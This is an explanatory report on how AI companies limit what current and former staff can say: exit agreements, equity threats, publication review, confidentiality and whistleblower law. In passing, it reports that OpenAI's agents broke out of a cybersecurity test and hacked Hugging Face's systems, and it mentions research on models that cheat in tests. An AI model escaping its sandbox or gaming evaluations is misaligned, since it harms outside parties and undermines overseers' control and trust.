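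The reversal took six days. Embarrassing press coverage surely helped, but pressure from OpenAI's own staff may have mattered more. Most of them had not noticed the condition until then, Kokotajlo recalled, and when they heard about it they began asking the leadership why the company could take their equity. Every employee expects to leave one day, so the threat to former staff applied to current staff too, which the secrecy clause had kept them from seeing. A concern about one model's safety would not give every employee the same personal reason to object, so there is no reason to expect leaders to give way as fast.

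### Anthropic's agreements

Soon afterwards, LessWrong users began discussing Anthropic, a company founded by former OpenAI employees that had a reputation for caution. One user wrote that he was confident, from private information, that Anthropic had asked at least some employees to promise never to criticise it or reveal that they had promised. He knew of no case in which it had withheld vested equity, but he thought the effect on public discussion was similarly bad.

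In July 2024 one of Anthropic's co-founders replied on the forum that the company had never tied non-disparagement to vested equity, but had routinely included non-disparagement terms in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He wrote that Anthropic had come to think these terms conflicted with its mission and had begun removing them from its standard agreements in June. He added that people who had signed them were free to say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce them against anyone who wanted to raise safety concerns.

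He conceded that some of the old agreements had been unclear about whether people could mention them. A former employee replied that his had explicitly forbidden him to discuss its existence. Anthropic had already released him from it.

Anthropic's terms were much milder than OpenAI's for the people signing them. Someone who refused a severance agreement lost money offered on top of their pay, and people who resign do not usually get severance. The clauses in the foreign employment contracts are more troubling in one respect, because employees had to agree to them on joining, before they had seen anything they might want to criticise, and refusing would presumably have meant losing the job.

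The difference was smaller for outsiders, and here the LessWrong user had a point. A secret promise to Anthropic could mislead a policymaker as much as one to OpenAI. Fewer people had probably signed at Anthropic, but outsiders couldn't tell who had.

OpenAI released most of its former employees from the promise altogether, while Anthropic's general assurance covered concerns about safety. Someone who wanted to criticise Anthropic's lobbying or its treatment of staff, for example, had less to rely on unless the company released them individually.

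### What leavers sign now

Exit agreements are private, and the public could read OpenAI's only because people leaked it. Most of what is known about the terms at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025 and 2026 comes from what the two companies said in 2024. OpenAI promised to change its "standard" paperwork. That promise would still allow it to negotiate a non-disparagement clause with a particular person, for example when settling a dispute. If the clause were secret, outsiders would be no better informed than they were before Piper's article.

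They can watch how departing employees behave. In July 2026 Fortune (2026) interviewed Ho, a researcher who had just left OpenAI to start a company. He argued that the labs were overvalued, that their chip suppliers were making the real money, and that the labs captured only a fraction of the value their models created. He held vested OpenAI equity at the time that he could not yet sell. Under the 2024 form, remarks like these might have put that equity at risk. Coxon also held OpenAI shares when he attacked the company by name in September 2026.

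Both cases suggest that OpenAI has kept its promise, though people who felt unable to speak would not have given the interview. Ho's criticism was also about business, and a company might more easily tolerate a former employee who doubts its valuation than one who says it is endangering the public.

The sums at stake have grown since Kokotajlo's refusal. OpenAI's stock-based pay averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025, across a staff of about 4,000, Fortune (2026) reported in February. Kokotajlo's equity was worth about $2 million after two years. The average employee received three-quarters of that in a single year, although a few very large packages may have raised the average. *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026) reports that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic had cashed out $14 billion by June 2026. If a company threatened to exclude departing employees from share sales today, they would stand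 to lose far more money than in 2024.

In December 2025, OpenAI told employees that it was ending a rule that new hires had to work for six months before any of their equity vested, according to *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction* (Nusca, 2025). The company was competing for recruits, and there is no sign that it had critics in mind. But a new employee who is alarmed by what she finds in her first months no longer has to stay for six months to leave with some equity.

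Equity can discourage criticism even when no contract mentions criticism. Someone with a million dollars in unsold units might prefer to wait until after the next sale to speak. Ho told Fortune that he was trying not to think about his own units.

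## What do AI companies stop their own researchers from publishing?

Ho and Coxon could criticise the labs publicly because they had already left. Researchers who stay usually have to submit a paper for publication review before sharing it outside the company.

In the cases that have become public, AI companies mostly held back or softened research that might help a competitor, make their own products look bad or get them sued. No company is known to have blocked a paper because it warned of human extinction. The closest case is Kokotajlo's scenarios of how AI might develop, which OpenAI kept internal. But outsiders learn about publication review only when somebody leaks a document or complains, so many cases may never have become public.

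### Who reads a draft, and what they change

Google's process is the best documented, because staff showed reporters internal web pages and emails in 2020. Google reviewed every paper its researchers wanted to submit elsewhere, mainly for problems such as leaked trade secrets. Three employees told Reuters that Google added a second round of review for "sensitive topics" in June 2020 (*Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’*, 2020). Google asked researchers to consult its legal, policy and public relations teams before starting work on any of these topics. There were dozens of them, including China, the oil industry, self-driving vehicles and bias in Google's own services.

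These teams look for different things. A security specialist worries that criminals will learn from a paper how to attack a product, and a lawyer that somebody will quote it in court. The public relations team may object to a paper that is accurate and reveals no secrets because it would make an unpleasant headline.

Reuters found three papers that Google's reviewers had toned down:

| Subject of the paper | Draft | After review |
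|---|---|---|
| How language models leak text they were trained on | "concerns" and "dangers" | "considerations" and "risks" |
| Systems that recommend content | They can promote "disinformation, discriminatory or otherwise unfair results" | They can promote "accurate information, fairness, and diversity of content" |
| Machine translation | Described how Google Translate was making mistakes | Mentioned using Google Translate, and separately that the method included fixing inaccurate translations |

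Nicholas Carlini, a co-author of the first paper, described the changes to it in an email to hundreds of colleagues in February 2021. He called the lawyers' edits "deeply insidious" and wrote that the lawyers had also made him and his co-authors delete a finding that AI leaked copyrighted content. Google replied that it had no problem with the paper's subject, but had edited the paper thoroughly because it used some legal terms inaccurately, according to Reuters' *Google to alter how it reviews research, recording reveals* (2021). That could explain why the lawyers cut the word "breach", which has a legal meaning, but not why they objected to "dangers".

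Google allowed all three papers to be published, so a count of refusals would miss them. But the published paper on recommendation systems described what such systems could do well, where the draft had warned about what they could do badly. A senior manager had told the researchers to "take great care to strike a positive tone", while adding that they shouldn't hide from the real challenges.

Review can also do damage just by being slow. The paper on leaked training data took more than 100 emails between researchers and reviewers. Suppose that in March Ines finishes her paper on models that cheat in tests, and in June legislators vote on whether to require independent testing. If her lab approves the paper in September, the legislators will have voted without it, even if the lab doesn't change a word. Next time, Ines may also pick a subject that is easier to get approved.

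It is hard to measure how much research companies hold back. Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research at the time, said that its researchers had published more than 200 papers on responsible AI in the previous year, among more than 1,000 projects in total. Those figures show that Google hadn't banned the subject, but not how many papers reviewers weakened or stopped, or how many papers researchers never started. The share of risk papers that reviewers blocked or changed would be more informative, but only the companies can calculate it.

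### Why Brundage found the limits too much

Miles Brundage helped write several versions of OpenAI's publication review policy and managed researchers who had to follow it. In the post announcing his departure in October 2024, he wrote that OpenAI had become so high-profile, and reviewed its output from so many angles, that he found it hard to publish on all the topics that were important to him. He thought it was reasonable for companies to set some limits, though he hadn't always agreed with OpenAI's, and wrote that "for me the constraints have become too much".

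His remark about the number of angles suggests how a company can hold back a lot of research even if nobody there wants to censor anything. Suppose Ines needs approval from six people, each of whom would pass nine drafts out of ten. If they decide independently, all six will approve her draft about 53 per cent of the time (0.9 to the sixth power), compared with 81 per cent for two reviewers. These numbers are only an illustration, because real reviewers usually ask for changes before they reject anything, and several may dislike the same paragraph. But as a company becomes better known, more of its departments have something to lose from an awkward paper, and more of them will want to see it before publication.

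Brundage did not accuse anyone of suppressing a finding. He didn't name any paper OpenAI had refused or any subject it had put off limits, so outsiders can't judge whether the reviewers were protecting secrets or the company's image. Advising OpenAI's leaders also left him no time for some subjects, and he thought some of his work on them would have more influence if he did it outside the industry. He wanted to be less biased, too. OpenAI said it supported his decision to leave.

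His account is credible partly because it is mild. He called the job he was leaving his dream job and told readers that most people who could work at OpenAI probably should, which someone with a grudge would not write. But he was still an employee when he published the post and hoped to keep working with his colleagues after he left, so he may have been more frustrated than he let on.

He had been able to publish a good deal, including his teams' work on the effects of language models on society, the regulation of frontier AI and controlling the supply of computing power. He thought policy research was more likely to belong outside the company than research on safety and security. One plausible reason is that OpenAI can use research on making its models more secure, but could lose money because of research on how governments should regulate it.

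Before he resigned, his team had been developing a scale for describing how advanced an AI system is, and he wrote that he hoped he and OpenAI could publish a paper on it soon. He could now start new papers without asking anyone, but he presumably still needed OpenAI's agreement to publish that one.

### OpenAI's economists

OpenAI's economic research team was part of Brundage's group until shortly before he left, when it moved to the company's new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji. About a year later, in September 2025, Tom Cunningham, an economist on the team, resigned. Sources told Wired that his farewell message to colleagues described a tension between doing serious research and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm" for OpenAI. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* adds that he had grown frustrated with limits on publishing certain kinds of work.

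Four sources told Wired that OpenAI had become more guarded about publishing research that suggested AI could be bad for the economy. Landymore reported for Futurism that at least two members of the research team had quit over it. OpenAI responded that it had only expanded the team's scope, according to the Wired summary quoted in CleanTechnica's *OpenAI Pushing Propaganda Over Research, Researchers Who Quit Argue* (2025).

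The sources were anonymous and described a growing reluctance, which is harder to check than a refusal. Cunningham's message is better evidence, because he put his complaint in writing to people who knew the team and could have contradicted him. But the message still gave his interpretation of what the company wanted.

OpenAI's answer doesn't really conflict with the complaint. If a company asks ten economists who study job losses to also study how AI helps small businesses, they will have less time to study job losses, even if nobody blocks a paper. Whether this counts as censorship depends on why the company widened the team's work, and the managers who made that decision are the ones who know.

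Cunningham co-authored research at OpenAI on how people use ChatGPT, which was less likely to embarrass the company than research on unemployment. He now works on AI evaluation methods at METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models.

### Altman's complaint about Helen Toner

In 2023, Sam Altman reprimanded Helen Toner, a member of OpenAI's board, over a paper she had written at Georgetown University, where she worked. OpenAI had no chance to review it. The paper criticised the hype around ChatGPT and the "race to the bottom" on safety that the chatbot may have started, and praised Anthropic for initially deciding not to release its chatbot Claude, according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle*.

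According to Futurism, The New York Times saw an email in which Altman said that the paper put OpenAI at risk while the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, was investigating the company over a data breach. The Times also reported that he tried to remove Toner from the board before she and other directors fired him that November. The New Yorker's source claimed that he had played board members off against each other to try to get her removed.

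Toner has since said that the dispute over the paper brought the conflict to a crisis, but that the directors fired Altman because, after years of his explanations, they could no longer believe him. OpenAI did not respond when Fortune (2024) asked about her account. Toner was part of the conflict, so her account should be treated with some caution, though the email supports what she says about the paper.

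Altman had some reason to worry, since regulators might well quote a board member who had implied in print that her own company was careless. But a regulator investigating OpenAI would want to know what its directors thought of its safety record. When a company holds back criticism because of its legal exposure, it withholds information from, among others, the officials who might act on it.

### Gebru's paper at Google

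In late 2020 Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, lost her job after a dispute over a paper about large language models, the technology that now runs chatbots. She had written it with Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and several Google colleagues. They warned about the energy needed to train the models, racist and sexist material in collections of text too large for anyone to check, and fluent machine-written text that could fool people. They also thought the models were drawing effort away from other research. Google already used one such model, BERT, in its search engine, as MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) noted.

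Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* has the full text of an email by Gebru and one by Dean. They agree that managers rejected the paper and that Gebru demanded to know more about the feedback and who had given it, but they disagree about most other things.

Dean wrote that the authors had given Google one day's notice of their deadline instead of the required two weeks, and had submitted the paper without waiting for feedback. The reviewers then decided that the paper ignored newer research on making models more efficient and less biased. Gebru had said she would leave unless Google met certain conditions, so Dean accepted her resignation.

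Gebru wrote that she had told the policy and public relations teams about the paper before she began writing it, and that for two months they only asked for updates. Then, at a meeting called with a few hours' notice, a senior manager told her to retract it within about a week. Her manager was allowed to read her the objections from a confidential document, but she was not allowed to know who had written them. She said Google had fired her.

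Gebru could have warned the public relations team months in advance and still missed the formal deadline for review. Dean's scientific objection is harder to accept as the whole explanation. Nicolas Le Roux, a Google researcher in Montreal, said that reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive material and "never for the quality of the literature review". The draft that MIT Technology Review saw cited 128 works, including some on efficiency and bias, but argued that those efforts hadn't gone far enough.

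Dean later told staff that citing environmental data "off by close to a factor of a hundred" was a problem. Gebru defended the citation. If Dean was right, the paper contained a serious mistake, but Google could have asked for a correction, and the conference had its own reviewers to catch errors. Reuters could not establish whether the paper had gone through the sensitive topics review, so people outside Google can't be certain that Google acted to protect its reputation.

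The paper was still published, at a conference in 2021. It listed "Shmargaret Shmitchell" as an author, a barely altered version of the name of Margaret Mitchell, who led the team with Gebru. Mitchell's lawyer said that Google had ordered her name removed. Nearly 2,700 Google employees signed a letter supporting Gebru. NPR (2020) reported that Sundar Pichai apologised to staff because Gebru's departure had led some of them to question their place at the company.

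Google then promised to make its review clearer. Dean admitted to staff in February 2021 that the sensitive topics process "is and was confusing", and another executive said most papers would need no extra vetting. Zoubin Ghahramani, the research director in charge of clarifying the rules, said Google needed to accept the discomfort of self-critical research.

### Google DeepMind's delays

Four years later Google was making publication harder again, this time mainly to protect its lead over competitors. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had introduced stricter vetting and more bureaucracy. The newspaper had spoken to seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025).

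The scientists said that DeepMind could hold back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months, and that researchers needed several approvals before publishing. It blocked other papers altogether, including some that revealed sensitive information about Gemini, Google's main family of models, or compared it unfavourably with its rivals. According to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*, DeepMind also stopped some papers on weaknesses in other companies' systems because it did not want to appear hostile.

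DeepMind replied that it still shared a lot of research with the academic world but acknowledged that its policy had changed, so the tightening is not in doubt. The claims about the six-month delay and the blocked comparisons depend on what seven scientists told one newspaper, though that is stronger evidence than one person's account.

One of them called being unable to publish "a career killer for a researcher", and for some it was a direct reason to leave. Scientists build their reputations on papers that other scientists can read, so a researcher with five years of secret results may find it hard to show a university what she achieved. Researchers therefore have a selfish reason to resign over publication limits as well as a public-spirited one.

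Google can also affect what its scientists publish by changing what they work on. In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that Google had reassigned most of the scientists who wrote the papers on AlphaFold, the system for predicting protein structures that earned DeepMind's founder a Nobel Prize. PYMNTS's *Google Reshuffles Nobel-Winning DeepMind AI Team* described this as part of an overhaul of DeepMind's research strategy. A scientist who moves to a product team will probably write fewer papers, whatever the review rules are.

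### When is holding research back justified?

Some review protects the public. If Ines finds a way to make her lab's model help with a cyberattack, publishing the exact method before the lab fixes the problem would help criminals more than anyone else. She could report that the weakness exists and how serious it is without including the instructions.

Trade secrecy may also make the public safer by accident. In 2017 Google researchers published the Transformer, the design on which OpenAI built its GPT models. Márquez recounts in *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* that a current DeepMind researcher told the Financial Times they could not imagine the company releasing that paper now. People who think the labs are racing dangerously fast have some reason to welcome this, since a company that keeps its best ideas to itself makes it harder for the others to catch up. This is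 probably the best argument for DeepMind's six-month delay, even though DeepMind was trying to protect its business.

It doesn't justify everything that DeepMind reportedly held back. Publishing a test in which Gemini did worse than a rival would help customers and regulators, and criminals would gain little from it. If DeepMind's researchers find a weakness in ChatGPT, the safe course is to tell OpenAI privately and publish once it has had time to fix the problem. Blocking the paper for fear of looking hostile protects relations between the two companies, and changing "dangers" to "risks" has even less benefit.

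The hardest cases arise when the same fact is both a trade secret and evidence of danger. How a lab trained its model may explain why the model cheats, and may also be what competitors most want to know. A person who had dealt with the labs told Reuters that this overlap led to arguments and redactions when outsiders reviewed the labs' models (*Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, 2026).

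### What outside evaluators can publish

Anthropic's proposed solution is to let outsiders see the evidence and publish their conclusions. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company can't make all its safety information public because some would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's, and said METR would publish its risk assessments.

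In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence" a few days later. But both companies kept asking for strict control over what evaluators published until at least 5 October, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters. One of them said Anthropic's position seemed to have shifted by 8 October.

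Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods and decided what to publish, but that it kept a right to approve reports by new evaluators while they learned how its models worked. OpenAI said it didn't want to approve whole reports. It usually removed secret details, and evaluators could say when it had made large cuts (Stan, 2026, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*). Letting evaluators disclose cuts is better than what Google's researchers had in 2020, when readers of the recommendation paper couldn't tell that anyone had changed it.

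In November, OpenAI announced its own pilot with METR and three other organisations. Altman had promised "employee level" access, but the pilot appeared much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

METR's work at Anthropic has allowed a rare comparison between a lab's private and public statements. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the same report, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and added that an overall speed-up of more than two seemed plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private report's main indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) argued that the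 gap between the two versions mattered more than the speed-up itself.

Anthropic's public sentence matched its best estimate, which it thought was more likely too high than too low. But a reader who saw only that sentence would not have known how close the estimate was to two, or how unsure Anthropic was about it.

An Anthropic researcher who found the wording too reassuring could probably have said so online. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that companies now let their top researchers post fairly freely on X, including about the AI race. But she would have needed the private figures to show why she disagreed, and the labs are much stricter about those. On 1 October OpenAI fired three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information.

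## What must former employees still keep secret?

A researcher who resigns from an AI company must still keep its secrets, though she no longer has to send it her papers for review. Even Kokotajlo, who refused OpenAI's exit agreement, wrote in simeon_c's LessWrong thread that he was "still not completely free to speak" because of what he had signed when he joined.

Beth Barnes, a former OpenAI researcher who founded METR, thought that confidentiality promises like this one held back more criticism of the labs than non-disparagement agreements did, because confidentiality already rules out any criticism based on what someone saw at work. If Barnes is right, OpenAI's reversal on non-disparagement in May 2024 freed former staff to make only the less informative criticisms, those based on public information.

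### Where the line runs

Confidentiality agreements at AI companies usually cover information such as training methods, the capabilities of unreleased models and security measures. People who sign them can usually still give opinions and discuss anything they learned elsewhere. One user in the LessWrong thread had signed OpenAI's agreements at least three times, to work there for a month, to attend an event and to give a talk at its office. He thought this was perfectly reasonable. Another user replied that full-time staff seemed to have signed something much more sweeping, judging by how the ones he had asked behaved. In his experience, people who weren't sure what they had promised shared almost nothing about the company.

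Ines is clearly free to say that AI might cause human extinction, which is an opinion, or that her old lab's published safety report is badly argued, since anyone can read it. But suppose she says that she used to expect AGI in ten years and now expects it in two. That is also an opinion, yet listeners will guess that something she saw at the lab changed her mind, and the lab's lawyers might argue that she hinted at a secret.

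Ines has good reason to say less than she is allowed to, since the lab can sue her for saying too much and nobody will notice what she leaves out. She could ask the lab for permission, but she would have to tell it what she was planning to say. One former OpenAI employee quoted in *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* did ask. OpenAI had released him from his promise not to criticise it, but he thought he still wasn't allowed to admit that the promise had existed, so he said nothing in public until the company gave him permission. He conceded that he may have been unusually cautious.

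Employees and companies also disagree about what counts as a secret. OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher, in April 2024 for leaking. He says the alleged leak was a planning document he had shared with outside researchers after removing the confidential parts. According to him, OpenAI objected to a line about planning for AGI in 2027 or 2028, which he didn't consider secret.

NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports similar accounts from three employees whom OpenAI fired in October 2026. Tomek Korbak had been the technical contact for the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research while they investigated how OpenAI's agents had hacked the software company Hugging Face. He wrote that OpenAI fired him over how he communicated with METR but did not tell him what he had said wrong. Mikita Balesni wrote that OpenAI had implied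 he leaked intellectual property, which he denied. Jasmine Wang said the company's reason for firing her was that she had accessed an executive's email.

OpenAI replied that all three had broken clear policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with outside evaluators. Outsiders can't tell who is right. But if employees believe Korbak, they will be careful about what they tell METR. Former employees may be even more careful, because they no longer have colleagues to ask about what they can share.

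### A lifelong promise at Google DeepMind

Some people have agreed, on joining a company, not to criticise it even after they leave. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, left Google DeepMind in October 2026 because she disagreed with Google's growing military work. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026) reports that she told the BBC she had decided to disregard a clause in her contract that in principle barred her from criticising Google for life. Because the clause was already in her contract, she could not have avoided it by refusing to sign anything when she left, as Kokotajlo did.

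Her colleagues in Britain then checked their own contracts and found similar clauses. Dozens joined an internal discussion, and some brought up George Orwell's *1984*. A Google executive told staff that the company did not apply the restriction to people who had left. Google also removed the part that outlasts employment from its new contracts. *‘Nice face of the devil’* (Breese, 2026) credits that change to Liguori's resignation. Google has not changed the old contracts, according to The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*.

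One DeepMind employee told The Washington Post that if the clause can't be enforced, "the reason is to basically intimidate people" (quoted in Wilkins, 2026, *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*). That may be too harsh, since companies often leave old wording in contracts out of inertia. But Google could write to everyone who signed and release them, as OpenAI did in 2024 with most of its former staff.

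Employees also know that a large technology company may enforce such a promise. Meta obtained an order that stops Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director at Facebook, from disparaging the company. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, reports that a British member of parliament said Wynn-Williams faced a $50,000 fine for each breach. Meta answered that she had signed the agreement voluntarily.

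### Owning shares in the company you want to criticise

Many former employees still hold equity in their old company, so they lose money if their criticism scares off customers or investors. For most people this is probably a weak reason to keep quiet. Someone with $2 million in shares would lose $20,000 if they gave an interview so damaging that the company lost 1 per cent of its value.

A former employee has more to fear from the lab's control over when she can sell her equity and how much. CNBC reported in June 2024 that in at least two of OpenAI's tender offers, former employees could sell no more than $2 million of their units, while current employees could sell up to $10 million. A former employee with $6 million in units would have needed three such offers to sell what a current employee could sell in one. OpenAI had told Vox that former employees could sell at the same price wherever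 they worked, but that did not rule out a much lower limit on how much they could sell.

OpenAI also had the right to buy back a former employee's units at "fair market value". With each new grant, employees had sent the US tax authority a form stating that its fair market value was zero, and some asked whether OpenAI could take their units for nothing. The company said it had never forced anyone to sell at that price.

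Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in June 2024 that under the agreements people signed on joining, employees could also lose their vested equity if OpenAI fired them "for cause", which included revealing secrets. OpenAI had recently withdrawn the clause. Hilton gave it credit for that, but thought employees might still fear that the company would fire them and sue for damages.

A former employee can avoid most of this by selling all their equity once the company holds a sale. Barnes sold all her OpenAI equity in 2023 to prevent a real or apparent conflict of interest in METR's work.

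Barnes said the financial penalties never affected her statements, but she wanted a reputation for keeping her promises so that labs would trust her with confidential information. People who leave to work on AI safety have a similar reason to be cautious even if they own no shares, because some of the most useful jobs outside the labs depend on access that the labs can refuse.

### The letter asking for a right to warn

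On 4 June 2024, less than two weeks after OpenAI released most of its former staff from their non-disparagement agreements, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were from OpenAI. Five of them, Hilton, Kokotajlo, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler, had left the company and gave their names. The other six, four current employees and two former ones, stayed anonymous. The letter was also signed by Ramana Kumar, formerly of Google DeepMind, and Neel Nanda, who worked there at the time and had previously been at Anthropic. Hinton and two other prominent AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, endorsed it.

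The signatories argued that AI companies knew much more than the public about what their systems could do and how well their safeguards worked. The companies had only weak duties to share this information with governments and none to share it with anyone else, and they had financial reasons to avoid oversight. Until governments supervised them effectively, current and former employees were among the few people who could hold the companies to account. But broad confidentiality agreements stopped employees from raising concerns with anyone except the companies. Ordinary whistleblower protection didn't help much, because it focuses on illegal activity and many of the risks were not yet regulated.

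They asked the companies to commit to four principles:

1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risk, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity.
2. It will give current and former employees a way to raise concerns with its board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation, and they will be able to verify that the process is anonymous.
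3. It will support open criticism and let them raise concerns publicly, as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The fourth principle went furthest, but the signatories attached conditions to it. They accepted that nobody should release confidential information unnecessarily, and that people should try the anonymous process first if an adequate one existed. If none did, they thought employees should stay free to go to the public. A company could therefore make such disclosures much rarer by building an adequate process.

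### The case for keeping secrets

Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, thought the fourth principle was "obviously crazy". He supported some kind of whistleblower protection, but thought this version would in effect let safety staff disclose whatever they judged fit. He thought leaks from a frontier lab could be dangerous even when well meant. He also worried about trust inside the labs. Leaders had long let employees talk publicly about the risk of catastrophe as long as they didn't reveal secrets, and product teams would stop inviting safety researchers to sensitive meetings if they thought the researchers might go public.

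Amanda Askell of Anthropic replied that colleagues did include her in launch discussions, knowing she might delay a launch, because they trusted her to be reasonable. Her experience answers only part of Achiam's worry, because objecting in a meeting is different from publishing the objection. Her colleagues might have felt differently if she had published.

Secrecy about security is the easiest kind to defend, because a leaked document could help thieves steal a model, and a lab can't get a model back once somebody has copied it. But if Ines says only that her lab protects its models badly, without giving details, the lab can deny it and the public has only her word. An independent organisation that could read her evidence in confidence would solve most of this problem, so the second principle is more important than its wording suggests.

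Companies could also define their secrets more narrowly. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, its public rules for managing catastrophic risks, outside reviewers of the company's risk reports have to protect confidential information such as a model's architecture, cost or size. They can publish anything else, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them. Departing employees with similar terms would be less unsure about what they must keep secret.

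### What the companies adopted

When the letter came out, OpenAI said it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. Google declined to comment. No company appears to have accepted all four principles, but several have adopted parts of them.

The companies have made the most concessions on agreements that forbid criticism. Anthropic has written its 2024 assurance about safety concerns into its *Responsible Scaling Policy* and applied it to any agreements it offers in future. OpenAI had already dropped these clauses from its standard exit paperwork before the letter appeared. Google has dropped the lifelong version, but only from new contracts.

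OpenAI and Anthropic have each adopted part of the principle on anonymous reporting. The letter did not prompt OpenAI's anonymous Integrity Line, which opened earlier, in April 2024. OpenAI (2026) says its compliance, legal, employee relations and security teams handle reports of possible violations, and that some issues may go to a committee of the board. In July 2025 OpenAI was the only frontier company that had published its whistleblowing policy, according to Whistleblower-Netzwerk (2025), a German group campaigning for the others to do the same.

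Anthropic has since published a policy for reporting suspected breaches of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. In March, it added more ways to report and a route for informal questions (Anthropic, 2026). Its board gets quarterly updates on the reports. AIWI, the AI Whistleblower Initiative, pointed out that the policy doesn't cover other misconduct or every violation of the law. OpenAI tells employees they may go to government agencies, but neither company's published commitments include a route to an independent expert organisation, which is probably what someone who distrusts the company would want most.

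Checking whether a company supports open criticism is much harder, since they all say they do. The Washington Post report that revealed Google's lifelong ban on criticism also quoted a company spokesperson saying that Google had "always encouraged an open dialogue" about safety.

No company is known to have adopted the fourth principle. OpenAI ruled it out in January 2026, saying that because of its technology's implications for US national security, current and former employees still may not reveal trade secrets except in disclosures the law protects. Anthropic promises to protect people who use its internal process from retaliation, but makes no such promise to those who publish confidential information.

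### Did the signatories have more to say?

Kristian Hammond, who directs a centre for AI safety at Northwestern University, had expected the letter to describe the dangers of AI. In *The Open Letter*, he called it "baffling" that the signatories were worried about a piece of paper instead, and wished they had started by speaking out themselves. He acknowledged that OpenAI might take all their money, but said they were smart people who could write books.

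Platformer was more sympathetic, but also found the accusations thin. Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in The New York Times that day was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a new version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing. Microsoft denied this at the time. Platformer complained that people who sign such letters don't connect their general fears to what their companies build and decide, though it acknowledged that their agreements might explain why.

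Writing books, as Hammond advises, doesn't get around confidentiality agreements, which cover books as well as interviews. The letter asked companies to change their contracts, so its focus on contracts is unsurprising. But the agreements can explain only why the signatories left out facts from inside the companies. Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI had fired for leaking, published 165 pages on the dangers of superintelligence on the same day as the letter. The signatories could have written at similar length about dangers that were already public.

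Some of them also had no secret to tell. Nanda said he had nothing he wanted to warn about at Google DeepMind or Anthropic, and had signed the letter because he thought any company trying to build AGI should protect employees who speak up. Kokotajlo had written that spring that he wasn't sure what he would want to say about OpenAI. For these two, at least, the letter was mainly a precaution.

The best test for the others would be what they say when the agreements don't apply, for instance in legally protected testimony. If they gave names, dates and test results, the agreements had been keeping something hidden, but if they only repeated the letter, Hammond would have been closer to the truth. Investigators could also compare the signatories' concerns with the companies' internal records from 2023 and 2024. METR and Redwood did something similar for the Hugging Face hack in 2026, when OpenAI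 let them examine its records. Their report clarified the scale of the attack and how badly the agents had behaved, so at least by then OpenAI's files held evidence about danger that its staff could not simply have published themselves.

Accounts from people who describe a company's internal dealings anyway are weaker evidence. *Why I Left Google DeepMind* describes a proposal that its author sent to the company's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, who passed it to senior policy staff. The proposal then stalled until Google signed a deal with the Pentagon that senior managers had insisted it would not sign. This is the kind of detail that Platformer missed in 2024, and it suggests that some people who leave do have specific things to tell. But it concerns a contract rather than a model's behaviour, and people with a story to tell are the most likely to take the risk of speaking.

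## Which laws protect AI staff who speak about risk?

American law gives little protection to a researcher who publicly describes a lab's internal dealings. She is mostly relying on the lab not to sue her or, if she still works there, fire her. The First Amendment restricts the government, not private employers, and a US company can usually dismiss someone for any reason the law doesn't forbid.

Most whistleblower laws protect only people who report illegal conduct to an authority. The United States has no single whistleblower law, as Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) explain in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act protects government employees, but not private employees, who report a "substantial and specific danger" even if nobody has broken the law. Private employees have separate laws for particular kinds of wrongdoing,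 and most states protect only reports of legal violations.

This patchwork of laws leaves gaps in protection for AI staff, because many of the dangers they worry about are legal and many of them want to warn the public. Sayidali and colleagues imagine an OpenAI employee who foresaw that a model might break out of a cybersecurity test and reach Hugging Face's systems, and told a government body. They think it is unclear whether the law would have protected her.

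Ines has a similar problem. She still works at her lab in San Francisco, where she tests models for dangerous abilities and manages nobody. Next week the lab will release a model that she thinks could help an amateur start an epidemic. As far as she knows, the release breaks no law. She could write an op-ed, report the danger to a regulator or tell a colleague.

### Can a company enforce a promise not to criticise it?

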